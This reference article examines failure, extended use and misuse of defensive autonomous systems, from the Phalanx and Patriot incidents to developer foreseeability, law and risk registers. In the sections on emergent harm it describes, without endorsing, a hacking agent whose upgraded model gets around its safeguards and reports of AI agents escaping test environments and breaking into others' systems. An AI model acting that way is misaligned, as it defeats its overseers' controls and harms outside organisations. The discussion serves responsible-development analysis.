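# When defensive autonomous systems fail or are misused, and what their developers can do

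## Dual-use defensive systems and three ways their use departs from their purpose

Many of the systems that protect ships, borders and computer networks act on their own because the threats arrive faster than a person can respond. Warships carry guns that open fire on incoming missiles, armies use lasers and jammers against drones, and companies run software that searches for intruders on their networks. These systems sometimes hurt the people they protect, their owners sometimes use them for other purposes, and outsiders sometimes use them in attacks. Engineers, lawyers and governments disagree about how much of this the developers could prevent.

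On 25 February 1991, off the coast of Kuwait, one American warship accidentally hit another with gunfire. The frigate USS Jarrett, which was supporting the battleship USS Missouri, carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon used as a ship's last defence against missiles. The crew had set it to auto-engage, a mode in which it picks targets and fires by itself. The crew of a British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar, and it came down between the two American ships. Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*,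 the Navy later described the damage as superficial. Nothing in the account suggests that the gun malfunctioned.

### The terms

The phrase "dual use" has a narrow and a broad sense. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful uses. Export-control officials still use it in roughly this narrow sense, for something with both civilian and military uses. The broad sense covers any technology with a good or harmless intended use and a harmful one that its developers did not intend. The broad sense is more useful for defensive systems, because even a purely military device can be used to protect or attack a ship, and a purely civilian one to guard a building or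 stalk the people in it. Dual use here therefore means that one technology can serve both a protective or peaceful purpose and a harmful one. A defensive system is one whose stated purpose is to protect people, property, networks or territory, whatever else it can do.

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. This definition is deliberately broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offer a similar base definition, which depends on the absence of "contemporaneous human input" and requires neither learning nor anything like intelligence. They point out that even landmines qualify under the broad definition common among states. Stricter definitions can also be politically useful. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction",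 which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means.

Under supervisory control, an autonomous machine acts while a person watches and may intervene. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons, defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one designed to let operators break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. With a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, a person chooses the target and the machine does the rest. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. A Phalanx on auto-engage with a sailor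 at the console fits the definition of supervisory control, though it is less clear whether the sailor can do anything useful in the seconds available.

### Why "defensive" describes a purpose

Military planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A gun that stops missiles has to complete them all: it must pick an object out of the radar picture, establish where it is, follow it, treat it as hostile, fire, and check whether it is still coming. A gun that attacks ships would follow the same steps in the same order. Lundgren and Wood find it difficult to draw a clean line between offensive and defensive weapons because so much depends on how they are used.

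Unarmed systems can also be dual-use. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines drone swarms that help rescuers find casualties after a disaster. The swarms also suit military reconnaissance and perhaps the coordination of strikes. Longo warns that data, algorithms and categories move between rescue and military use unless designers build in limits on what the system can be used for from the start.

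Under American policy, the review an autonomous weapon needs depends partly on its intended use. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases, vehicles and ships, provided the targets are objects and not people. The same gun would need review if the military intended it for a different class of target. A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new review if its missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those approved.

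A system's capabilities still affect how it can be used. A gun bolted to a pier cannot advance, and Lundgren and Wood treat the ability to move as a core feature of offensive systems. Short range, a fixed mount and software that recognises only a few kinds of object each make some other uses harder, but a system can be labelled "defensive" without having any of these limits.

### Failure, extended use and misuse

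A failure is harm that a system causes in the role it was built for, without anyone intending the harm. The Missouri incident was a failure, as were the attacks by Patriot missile batteries on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The people involved are usually a trained crew doing their job. Of the three ways, failure is the one developers can know most about beforehand, because they have the specifications, the test results and a fair idea of the surroundings. Warships routinely carry chaff, so anyone designing a gun to protect them could have asked what it would do when a nearby ship launched some.

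In its directive, the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it expressly rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never fires. After a failure, the developer can correct the software, rewrite the training or withdraw the product, provided the customer reports what happened and installs the correction. The department also counts enemy hacking and decoys among the causes of failure. For a developer, it makes more sense to class a hijacked system as misuse, because the attacker intends the harm and will adapt to the repair.

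Extended use can occur without any malfunction. The lawful owner applies the system to a purpose, place or group of people outside its stated purpose, and may break no law. Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks of civilian AI into misuse, accidents and slow structural effects on society, with no separate category for extended use. It deserves one because the developer's position is so different. The developer knows the customer's name, has signed a contract and often still supplies parts and updates. Before the sale, the developer can look at what else the customer does and ask whether the product would help with it. Afterwards, the developer can use the contract and its continuing support as leverage, but these may have little influence on a government that has its own technicians and can pass the equipment on.

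A case from the Texas border loosely fits "extended use". In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a counter-drone laser near El Paso. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) identifies the weapon as a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment and lent to the agency by the Army. An official told Altman and Newdick that no one had fired a laser weapon at drones in the continental United States before. Less than a year and a half earlier, military officials had said that such weapons were not yet an option at home, because their side effects matter more there than in a war zone. Both the user and the place were new, but it is unclear whether AeroVironment had this setting in mind from the beginning.

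About two weeks later, the military fired the same type of laser at a "seemingly threatening" drone some 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited in *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). This second shot was a failure made more likely by the new setting, where several agencies were flying and shooting in the same airspace. Members of Congress blamed poor coordination among them. The Federal Aviation Administration and the military did not announce a completed safety assessment of a counter-drone laser until April, after both firings. The assessment found no "undue risk to passenger aircraft" (FAA, 2026).

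Misuse is deliberate harmful use against the developer's terms or wishes, typically by people who have bought, stolen, downloaded or copied the system. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has said it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but Boulanin and colleagues note that fighters have used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. Calling a use misuse in this sense does not imply that the user is in the wrong. A Ukrainian soldier who arms a DJI drone to defend a village misuses it by DJI's standard, though few other people would call it misuse. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) makes the same reservation about military use in general. It compares Ukrainian manufacturers, who build attack drones using the free flight-control program Betaflight, with the Islamic State, which has used shop-bought drones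 and free software for attacks for almost a decade.

A developer can often guess what kind of misuse will occur, but seldom who will do it or when. Righetti and Boulanin think it is easy to foresee that open-source software for steering a drone by camera could be used for surveillance or strikes. The likelihood is harder to judge, and depends on how finished the software is and who can get it. A developer's control after release depends heavily on choices made before it. DJI's declaration by itself restrained very few people. A company that runs its product as an online service can close an account, but one that has published its code cannot take it back. Makers of security tools that hackers also use face the same problem. Righetti and Boulanin list measures between open and closed release: releasing in stages, giving access only to checked users, offering a version with reduced functions,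 setting licence terms, and geofencing, which is software that keeps a machine inside set boundaries.

### An invented example: the guard drone

Suppose a company sells a drone that patrols a fuel depot at night. It has a thermal camera and software that recognises people, and it follows anyone inside the fence at a distance of ten metres, shining a floodlight and sounding a siren, until help comes. Authorised staff wear a radio badge that stops the drone from following them. A guard watches the video and can call the drone off.

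One night a maintenance worker whose badge has a flat battery climbs a storage tank to look at a valve. The drone closes in, the worker startles and falls, and the guard reaches for the button too late. This is a failure, and the company could have foreseen it, since batteries run flat and people work at night. Within days, it can send out an update that keeps the drone well back from anyone on a ladder or a roof.

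In the spring the depot's staff go on strike. The manager opens the settings, moves the patrol boundary out to the public road, and has the drone follow the pickets and record their faces. Every component works as the manual describes. The company that made the drone knows this customer, and when it made the boundary adjustable, it could have asked who might want to move it and why. If it ever hears about the pickets, it can now cite the contract or stop servicing the drone.

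A year later a thief buys a used unit, takes off the siren and the light, and flies it over a warehouse to learn the guards' rounds. The company has never heard of the thief. It can ground the drone if the drone has to log in to the company's server before take-off, but otherwise it can do almost nothing.

In all three cases, the drone finds a person and stays close, but a remedy for one case may not work in the others. A boundary that only the company could change would have stopped the manager. It would not have helped the worker, who was inside the fence, and it might not have stopped the thief, who could have replaced the software. Better recognition of people in the dark might have prevented the worker's fall, but it would also have made the drone more useful to the thief.

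### What the public record leaves out

Hours before Jarrett hit Missouri, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship. One fell into the sea. The other passed close astern, and HMS Gloucester shot it down, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records. People remember that interception because it was the first of its kind in combat, but hardly anyone remembers that Missouri's four Phalanx guns were on auto-engage during the attack and did not fire. There is little record of the hours in which an automatic gun harms nobody, and without one nobody can calculate how often such guns go wrong. It is also hard to calculate how often the border lasers go wrong. Funk and Toropin cite an official count of more than 27,000 drones detected within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, but that count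 does not show how many of the drones were hostile, or how often a laser crew would have judged them correctly.

Armed forces are slow to disclose what happened. The US Navy issued its statement on the Jarrett incident six and a half months after the war. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, and the investigation became public about a year later, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The facts can remain unclear even when a shooting happens inside the United States. Funk and Toropin write that the first border laser hit nothing, while Altman and Newdick cite several reports that it hit a party balloon. The two accounts also give different days for the downing of the agency's drone, and the official statement did not settle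 exactly what had happened.

Companies have even more freedom over what misuse they disclose, and those that do not look for it will have none to report. The public knows that criminals used Anthropic's AI model Claude for data theft and extortion in 2025 because Anthropic chose to report it. Boulanin and colleagues call the major AI companies "unevenly transparent" about how they manage risk, and smaller firms told them that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

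Failures attract more attention than successes, which makes these systems look worse than they are, but secrecy also hides some failures, which makes them look better. We can therefore use the known cases to learn how the systems go wrong, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens.

They are weaker still as evidence that nobody should have built a given system, because people can also die when a defence does not fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. Stark also had a Phalanx. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, its captain, Glenn Brindel, said that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put it on standby about a minute before the impact. Automatic mode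 might not have saved the ship. But a list of harmful firings would include Jarrett, which suffered superficial damage, and leave out Stark. Anyone who argues from such a list still has to estimate what the missiles would have done if there had been no gun to stop them.

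## Deciding which uses a developer should have foreseen

The company that made the guard drone could easily have predicted that a badge's battery would go flat. It might have predicted that a manager would turn the drone on strikers. It knew nothing about the thief. How much blame it deserves in each case depends partly on what a careful developer would have expected when the drone went on sale. Lawyers and philosophers call this test reasonable foreseeability. People disagree about how much responsibility the test places on the maker, and it is hard to apply fairly after the harm has happened.

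### The argument for holding makers responsible

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply the test to people who build AI for civilian purposes and then see it used in conflicts. They begin by claiming that intentions alone do not determine responsibility. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is responsible for the injury, even if they refused to think about where the rock would land. Now suppose that a machine kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, nobody should blame you for a death your breathing causes. The cases differ because only the rock-thrower could reasonably have foreseen the result, whether or not they actually did.

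The next premise is the factual claim that armies and armed groups will use civilian AI, and that everyone in the industry can know this. Ukraine has used Clearview AI's commercial face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. The defence software company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on a freely available language model from EleutherAI, and Trusilo and Danks found no sign that anyone had designed that model for war. They also expect civilian AI to be used in military logistics and intelligence, and in disinformation campaigns that stop short of war. Since developers can foresee these uses, they bear some responsibility for them by default, whether or not they want them to happen.

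A developer can reduce this responsibility, or even shed it, by making the foreseeable harm less likely. Trusilo and Danks propose three measures. First, before release, the developer would compare how much the system adds to the abilities of novices and experts, for instance college students and experienced commanders planning an operation. Second, the developer would hide a mark in the model's parameters so that investigators who obtain a copy can trace where it came from, though Trusilo and Danks knew of no working example when they proposed this. Third, the developer would watch for conflict-related uses and report them to a government-run clearinghouse.

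Trusilo and Danks exclude systems designed from the start for security, so their paper does not cover the guard drone or the Phalanx. Their reasoning still seems to apply to both. A company that sells protection against intruders has already had to think about intruders, so it seems reasonable to expect it to consider what they might do with its product.

They argue that a software company can be blamed for misuse of its AI, even though nobody blames a hammer manufacturer when someone commits murder with a hammer. AI differs, they say, because it improves so many other technologies at once. Flight technology can carry a missile to its target, but it cannot help to design the missile or choose the target.

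A hammer maker can foresee that somebody will hit a person with a hammer. If we excuse the maker anyway, it must be because a hammer does limited harm, adds little to what an attacker could do with a brick, and cannot be redesigned to be harmless and still useful. A developer has to consider severity, added capability and available remedies for each product. Developers of nearly all software can foresee that someone will use it in a war, so foreseeing this hardly helps them decide what to change.

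### The user's share

The rival view is that whoever uses a tool bears the primary responsibility for what it does. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, discuss AI agents that break into computer systems to test their security. They draw an analogy with the law on principals and agents, under which a person who delegates a task remains answerable for what the delegate foreseeably does. By this analogy, a user could not pass all the responsibility to the makers of the tool or of the model inside it unless one of them had hidden something malicious there. This makes practical sense because the user picks the target, knows the reason and is present when the tool is used, while the maker may have finished work years earlier.

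The law of war also places responsibility first on the user. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, consider a hypothetical commander who relies on an AI system's advice and causes excessive civilian casualties. A commentary on the case raises the question of whether the commander or the developers are at fault. Sari and Evans reply that, whatever the ethical answer, the commander almost certainly broke the legal duties to verify the target and to refrain from a disproportionate attack. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, fear that governments that ask for AI that is "lawful by design" will rely on suppliers to ensure that it complies with the law. Few suppliers advertise any expertise in humanitarian law, which the websites and job pages of Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Lockheed Martin and others hardly mention.

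A developer can still be responsible when others are too, because one party can bear more responsibility without another bearing less. Happe and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that by default assigns full responsibility to everyone whose actions contributed to the harm, regardless of intention. This default can be overridden, and a developer's most natural argument for an exception is that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

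### Hindsight and emergent harm

People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in a legal setting in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a case in which a city had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of the participants who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Among other participants, who were told that the flood had happened, a majority called the city negligent for not paying. An attempt to correct for the bias made no significant difference.

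Hindsight makes it easy to say that the designers of the Phalanx should have thought about a neighbouring ship's chaff. The best safeguard against hindsight is evidence from before the event, such as a test result, a similar accident, or a written warning like the one the engineering psychologist John Hawley gave about the Patriot missile system in 1992, eleven years before its batteries fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq. Without such evidence, we should be slower to call a harm foreseeable.

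Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish foreseeable harm from emergent harm. A developer builds a hacking agent with the best available safeguards to keep it from attacking anything outside the agreed targets. Later, the user switches to a different language model, or the model's provider upgrades it. The tool itself is unchanged, but the new model can get around the safeguards and does so. They stipulate that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the new ability or the way around the safeguards. Blaming the developer would then mean "backdating accountability" to a time when the developer could neither know of the danger nor prevent it. The grounds for blame are therefore weaker, although the developer still helped cause the harm and may still have duties that come with the role.

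This is hard to disagree with, but it depends heavily on the stipulation, and it is unclear how often that would hold in practice. Happe and colleagues cite a hacking agent called cochise whose success rate reportedly rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models. A developer who lets users swap the model can therefore expect a much stronger one to arrive, even without knowing what it will do. That is enough to justify putting the limits outside the model's reach, or making the tool refuse models that nobody has tested with it. Happe and colleagues also want developers to publish an analysis of what could go wrong when others modify the tool, which suggests that they too consider such changes broadly predictable.

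A harm can also stop being emergent suddenly. In July 2026, reports appeared that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Even if a developer could reasonably have overlooked that risk in June, anyone who ran a similar test in August had to plan for an escape.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes foreseeability a legal duty. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". EU law on machinery safety contains a similar phrase, meant more for careless or impatient workers than for criminals. "Misuse" in the Act therefore covers more than deliberate abuse against the developer's wishes. It would include the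 depot manager's filming of the pickets, which is extended use in this reference's terms, and a tired guard's leaving the drone in the wrong mode. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents. A voluntary code of practice for the makers of general-purpose models is much more demanding on that subject.

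The Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to assess the risks from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and warn of them in the instructions. Most of the Act's duties apply only to this category, which covers certain safety-related products and systems intended for listed areas such as education and justice. A drone that detects warm bodies without identifying anyone may well fall outside it. If a customer gives the drone a new purpose that is high-risk, such as recognising faces from a distance, the Act treats the customer as the new provider and transfers the maker's duties to them. So in cases of extended use, the law sometimes comes closer to the view that the user is responsible.

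The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others. Many defensive systems will never be subject to them, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a company that sells the same drone to an army and to a fuel depot must still comply when it sells to the depot. Trusilo and Danks, writing about an earlier draft of the Act, doubted that anyone could draw a clear boundary between military and civilian AI.

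### What humanitarian law can require of companies

For systems used in war, the main body of law is international humanitarian law. Companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, as states are, but the law can still affect them. *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that this law directly binds individuals, including company staff, whose activities are closely enough connected to an armed conflict. Companies and their employees can also be liable as accomplices to other people's violations, mostly under national law. The ICRC advises companies to identify which of their activities are connected to conflicts and to train staff to notice when they need legal advice.

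Under Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957, as Sari and Evans explain, it is a crime to commit a grave breach of the conventions or to help someone else commit one. An employee who supplies a targeting system to the armed forces could in principle be liable for aiding a disproportionate attack. The British government also refuses export licences where it sees a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods in serious violations.

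Nearly all of these rules cover how a system is used rather than how a company designs it. Article 36, a treaty provision, obliges states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, but it does not apply to a company that develops one on its own initiative. Sari and Evans find a "distinct lack" of international rules requiring companies to design only AI that armies can use lawfully. A start-up can spend years of investors' money on a product and then learn that British forces cannot lawfully use it. The defence ministry would then have to pay for a redesign or risk breaking the law. By that point the company has already made choices that affect whether lawful use is possible. Bruun and Goussac give the example of the threshold at which the software classifies something as a target.

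Suppliers may also put themselves in danger. In early 2026, Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served many civilian customers, according to SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026). Two years earlier, Trusilo and Danks had listed attacks on civilian AI systems among the outcomes developers should foresee.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wants to fill part of the gap with voluntary standards. In February, at an international summit on military AI, it launched a project with the UN human rights office to develop a *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (UNIDIR, 2026). The framework is to combine principles with practical guidelines, and the project covers issues from design, data and testing to support after delivery. In October, Khotcholava (2026)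 made the case for the project to governments in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, arguing that states need a shared framework for how companies should behave because companies' design choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. Microsoft and Hitachi America are among the contributors, but taking part does not commit them to anything. The framework will probably have the most effect if defence ministries start to copy it into their contracts.

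### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a small American company's attempt to imagine how its own software could be misused. The company used a generative model to propose possible medicines, scoring molecules higher if they looked useful and lower if they were predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on emerging threats, the researchers reversed the penalty, so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. In under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold.

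The figure counts a computer's predictions. Nobody made any of the molecules for the study or tested their toxicity, and the study did not show that someone with the list could produce or use a weapon. Doing so would take equipment, skill and materials, some of which governments control. Trusilo and Danks cite the study as evidence of a foreseeable threat, but they also note that someone would first have to synthesise the substances.

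The experiment by Urbina and colleagues is stronger evidence about foresight. They were experts in their field, and they admitted that before the invitation they had hardly thought about such misuse. Yet the misuse took only a simple change to the goal of a model they already had. By Trusilo and Danks's standard it was foreseeable, even though nobody at the company had foreseen it. The experiment soon became a standard example in debates about AI and chemical weapons. In October 2023, a US executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks, such as by helping people make these weapons.

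### A register of foreseeable uses

Developers can ask the same question about every product without being prompted. They can, for example, keep a register, a dated table that lists the uses they expect and a measure against each harmful one. For the guard drone, the company could build the register in six steps.

1. List what the product does, leaving out what it is for. The drone finds people in the dark, follows them, recognises staff badges, makes light and noise, records video and stays inside a boundary.
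2. Invert each goal. "Ignore anyone with a badge" becomes "find the person with this badge". "Keep ten metres away" becomes "close in", and "attract attention" becomes "avoid it".
3. List who is likely to get hold of it. Depot owners and security firms will buy it new. Others will buy it second-hand or steal it.
4. Look for precedents. The Islamic State's shop-bought drones and the border laser near El Paso both belong on the list.
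5. Rate the likelihood and severity of each harmful use.
6. Choose a measure, and name one person who has to carry it out.

Suppose the company expects to have 500 drones in service for five years. It rates likelihood by the chance that a use will cause harm at least once in that time. A rating of 1 means under 1%, 2 means 1–10%, 3 means 10–50%, 4 means 50–90% and 5 means more than 90%. For severity, 1 is a nuisance, 2 a theft or minor injury, 3 lasting damage to someone's health, job or privacy, 4 a death and 5 several deaths. The company multiplies the two ratings to get the score.

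| Use | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Measure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone startles a worker with a flat badge, who falls | 3 | 4 | 12 | Stay well back from ladders and roofs | Flight software lead |
| Customer films people outside the fence | 4 | 3 | 12 | Company must approve boundary changes | Customer accounts manager |
| Manager tracks one employee by their badge | 3 | 3 | 9 | Badge transmits "authorised" but no personal number | Radio engineer |
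| Thief scouts a warehouse | 3 | 2 | 6 | Owner must log in before take-off | Online services manager |
| Armed group guides an attack with it | 1 | 5 | 5 | Drone runs only software signed by the company | Security engineer |

The inversion step produced the row about tracking an employee. The remedy costs almost nothing while the badge is still being designed, but after the sale it would mean replacing every badge. In the picket case, the company could also use its contracts to limit where customers may fly the drone.

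### Where the scores mislead

The ratings are less precise than they look because they can depend on rates that nobody has measured. In the case of the falling worker, the company might guess that each drone meets someone with a flat badge twice a year, which makes 5,000 encounters over five years, and that one encounter in 10,000 ends in a fatal fall. It should then expect 0.5 deaths, or roughly a 39% chance of at least one, which gives a likelihood of 3. If the true rate of fatal falls is one in 1,000, it should expect five deaths, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. The likelihood then becomes 5, and the score rises from 12 to 20. The score rises by the same amount if the guess was right but the company sells ten times as many drones.

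Multiplying the ratings can also put the rows in the wrong order. In the table, the thief scores 6 and the armed group scores 5. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a theft worth €20,000, and a 0.5% chance of an attack that kills ten people. The expected loss from the theft is €6,000. The expected number of deaths from the attack is 0.05, and if the company values preventing a death at €3 million, this comes to €150,000, or 25 times as much. A company that works down the list by score would still deal with the thief first. A wiser approach would be to discuss every row with a severity of 5, whatever its score.

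The likelihood of deliberate harm can change in response to safeguards. A thief may adapt to a login screen, so the company has to reassess its likelihood rating after adding the screen, and probably again after the first theft.

The worst error is a missing row, because a use that nobody listed gets no score. Trusilo and Danks's comparison of novices and experts could help find missing rows if the company gave the drone to people who had no part in building it. A union representative would probably think of the pickets sooner than an engineer would. Some company lawyers will dislike keeping the register, because a row with no measure beside it could later prove that the company knew of the danger. But a dated register also records what the developers thought before anyone knew the outcome, which people judging in hindsight cannot reconstruct.

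### Comparison with hazard analysis and the NIST guidance

Safety engineers have more thorough methods for finding failures, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, given in the wrong situation, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each hazardous case could come about.

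Applying STPA to the guard drone would reveal two problems behind the worker's accident. The drone's software gives the command "follow" when a person is on a storage tank, and the guard's command to call it off comes too late. The register's single row about a flat badge would miss the second problem, which would remain even if every battery were full. STPA also requires no guesses about likelihood. But in its basic form, it starts with the system's intended job and the people who run it, so it is less likely to reveal that a manager could use a badge to track someone. A developer with time for both could use STPA for failures and the register for extended use and misuse.

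For misuse of large AI models, the closest official counterpart is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first step is also for developers to anticipate who might misuse a model and for what, but it puts much more weight on measurement. In the second public draft, of January 2025, NIST added an appendix on methods for evaluating what a model can do. That draft is the latest public version. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and the comments were still under review at the end of that year. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the draft's fuller advice for the different companies in the supply chain but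 asked for changes to the part on risk thresholds.

Risk thresholds were already in dispute in the first draft, of July 2024. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response with the same title as the draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing an estimated risk with a maximum acceptable one. They preferred that the decision also depend on what the model can do and whether adequate safeguards are in place. Their advice suits the guard drone too, because the company can test whether its drone will run altered software but can only guess how many armed groups will try to run it.

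Schuett and colleagues also found the scope of the draft unclear. The draft took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the 2023 executive order, which requires tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications. They estimated that at least 180 released models might meet the criteria for size and training method, though few if any of them posed serious risks. Specialised tools for biological design could be dangerous without meeting the definition, so Schuett and colleagues recommended that NIST extend at least parts of the guidance to such tools. The definition would almost certainly also have excluded a specialised drug-discovery model like the one Urbina and colleagues reversed.

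## Matching the automation to where it will be used: the Patriot missile system

A developer can correctly foresee how a system will be used and still misjudge the conditions. The makers of the Patriot missile system knew that the US Army would use it against hostile aircraft, and later against missiles. They did not expect a battery to run for days without a restart, and they took the logic of its automatic mode from a system meant for nuclear war. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 Americans, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. Investigators examined all three failures, so there is unusually detailed evidence of what can happen when an army moves automation from one setting to another.

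### Two modes, one of them borrowed

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. Six batteries usually form a battalion, and a command centre coordinates them. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) is the fullest account of the system's automation. Hawley began studying the system in the late 1970s and warned about it in 1992.

In both of Patriot's modes, the computer picks objects out of the radar picture, classifies them and works out how to hit them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is too distracted or confused to act, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

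Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor about the rules for the automatic mode and learned that they were adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. In such a war, as the news site Breaking Defense points out, nearly everything on its radar would have been hostile, and one missed warhead could have killed millions. It therefore made sense for a person to give a single go-ahead and leave the rest of the battle under computer control.

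Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Its automatic mode is also nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement while the computer is running it.

The Army understood some of this from the start. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because Safeguard had made it available and because some Cold War emergency might call for it, so only the guidance kept crews from using it. They switched to automatic at the first new threat, in 1991, when Iraq fired Scuds, which are crude ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Even Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for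 semi-automatic mode.

### Dhahran: a clock that ran slow

On 25 February 1991, a Scud struck an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base was running but never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

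To follow a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where the missile will be at the next radar scan. It ignores everything outside a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and continues tracking it.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so after one hour it stood at 36,000. To turn the count into seconds, the software had to multiply it by 0.1. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one-third exactly as a decimal, because the digits never end:

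$$0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, held numbers in registers of 24 bits and cut off the remaining digits. This made its value for 0.1 too small by about 0.000000095, so the clock lost roughly a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. After *h* hours of running, the loss comes to:

$$0.000000095 \times 36{,}000 \times h \approx 0.0034\,h \ \text{seconds}$$

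After 100 hours the clock was about 0.34 seconds behind. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

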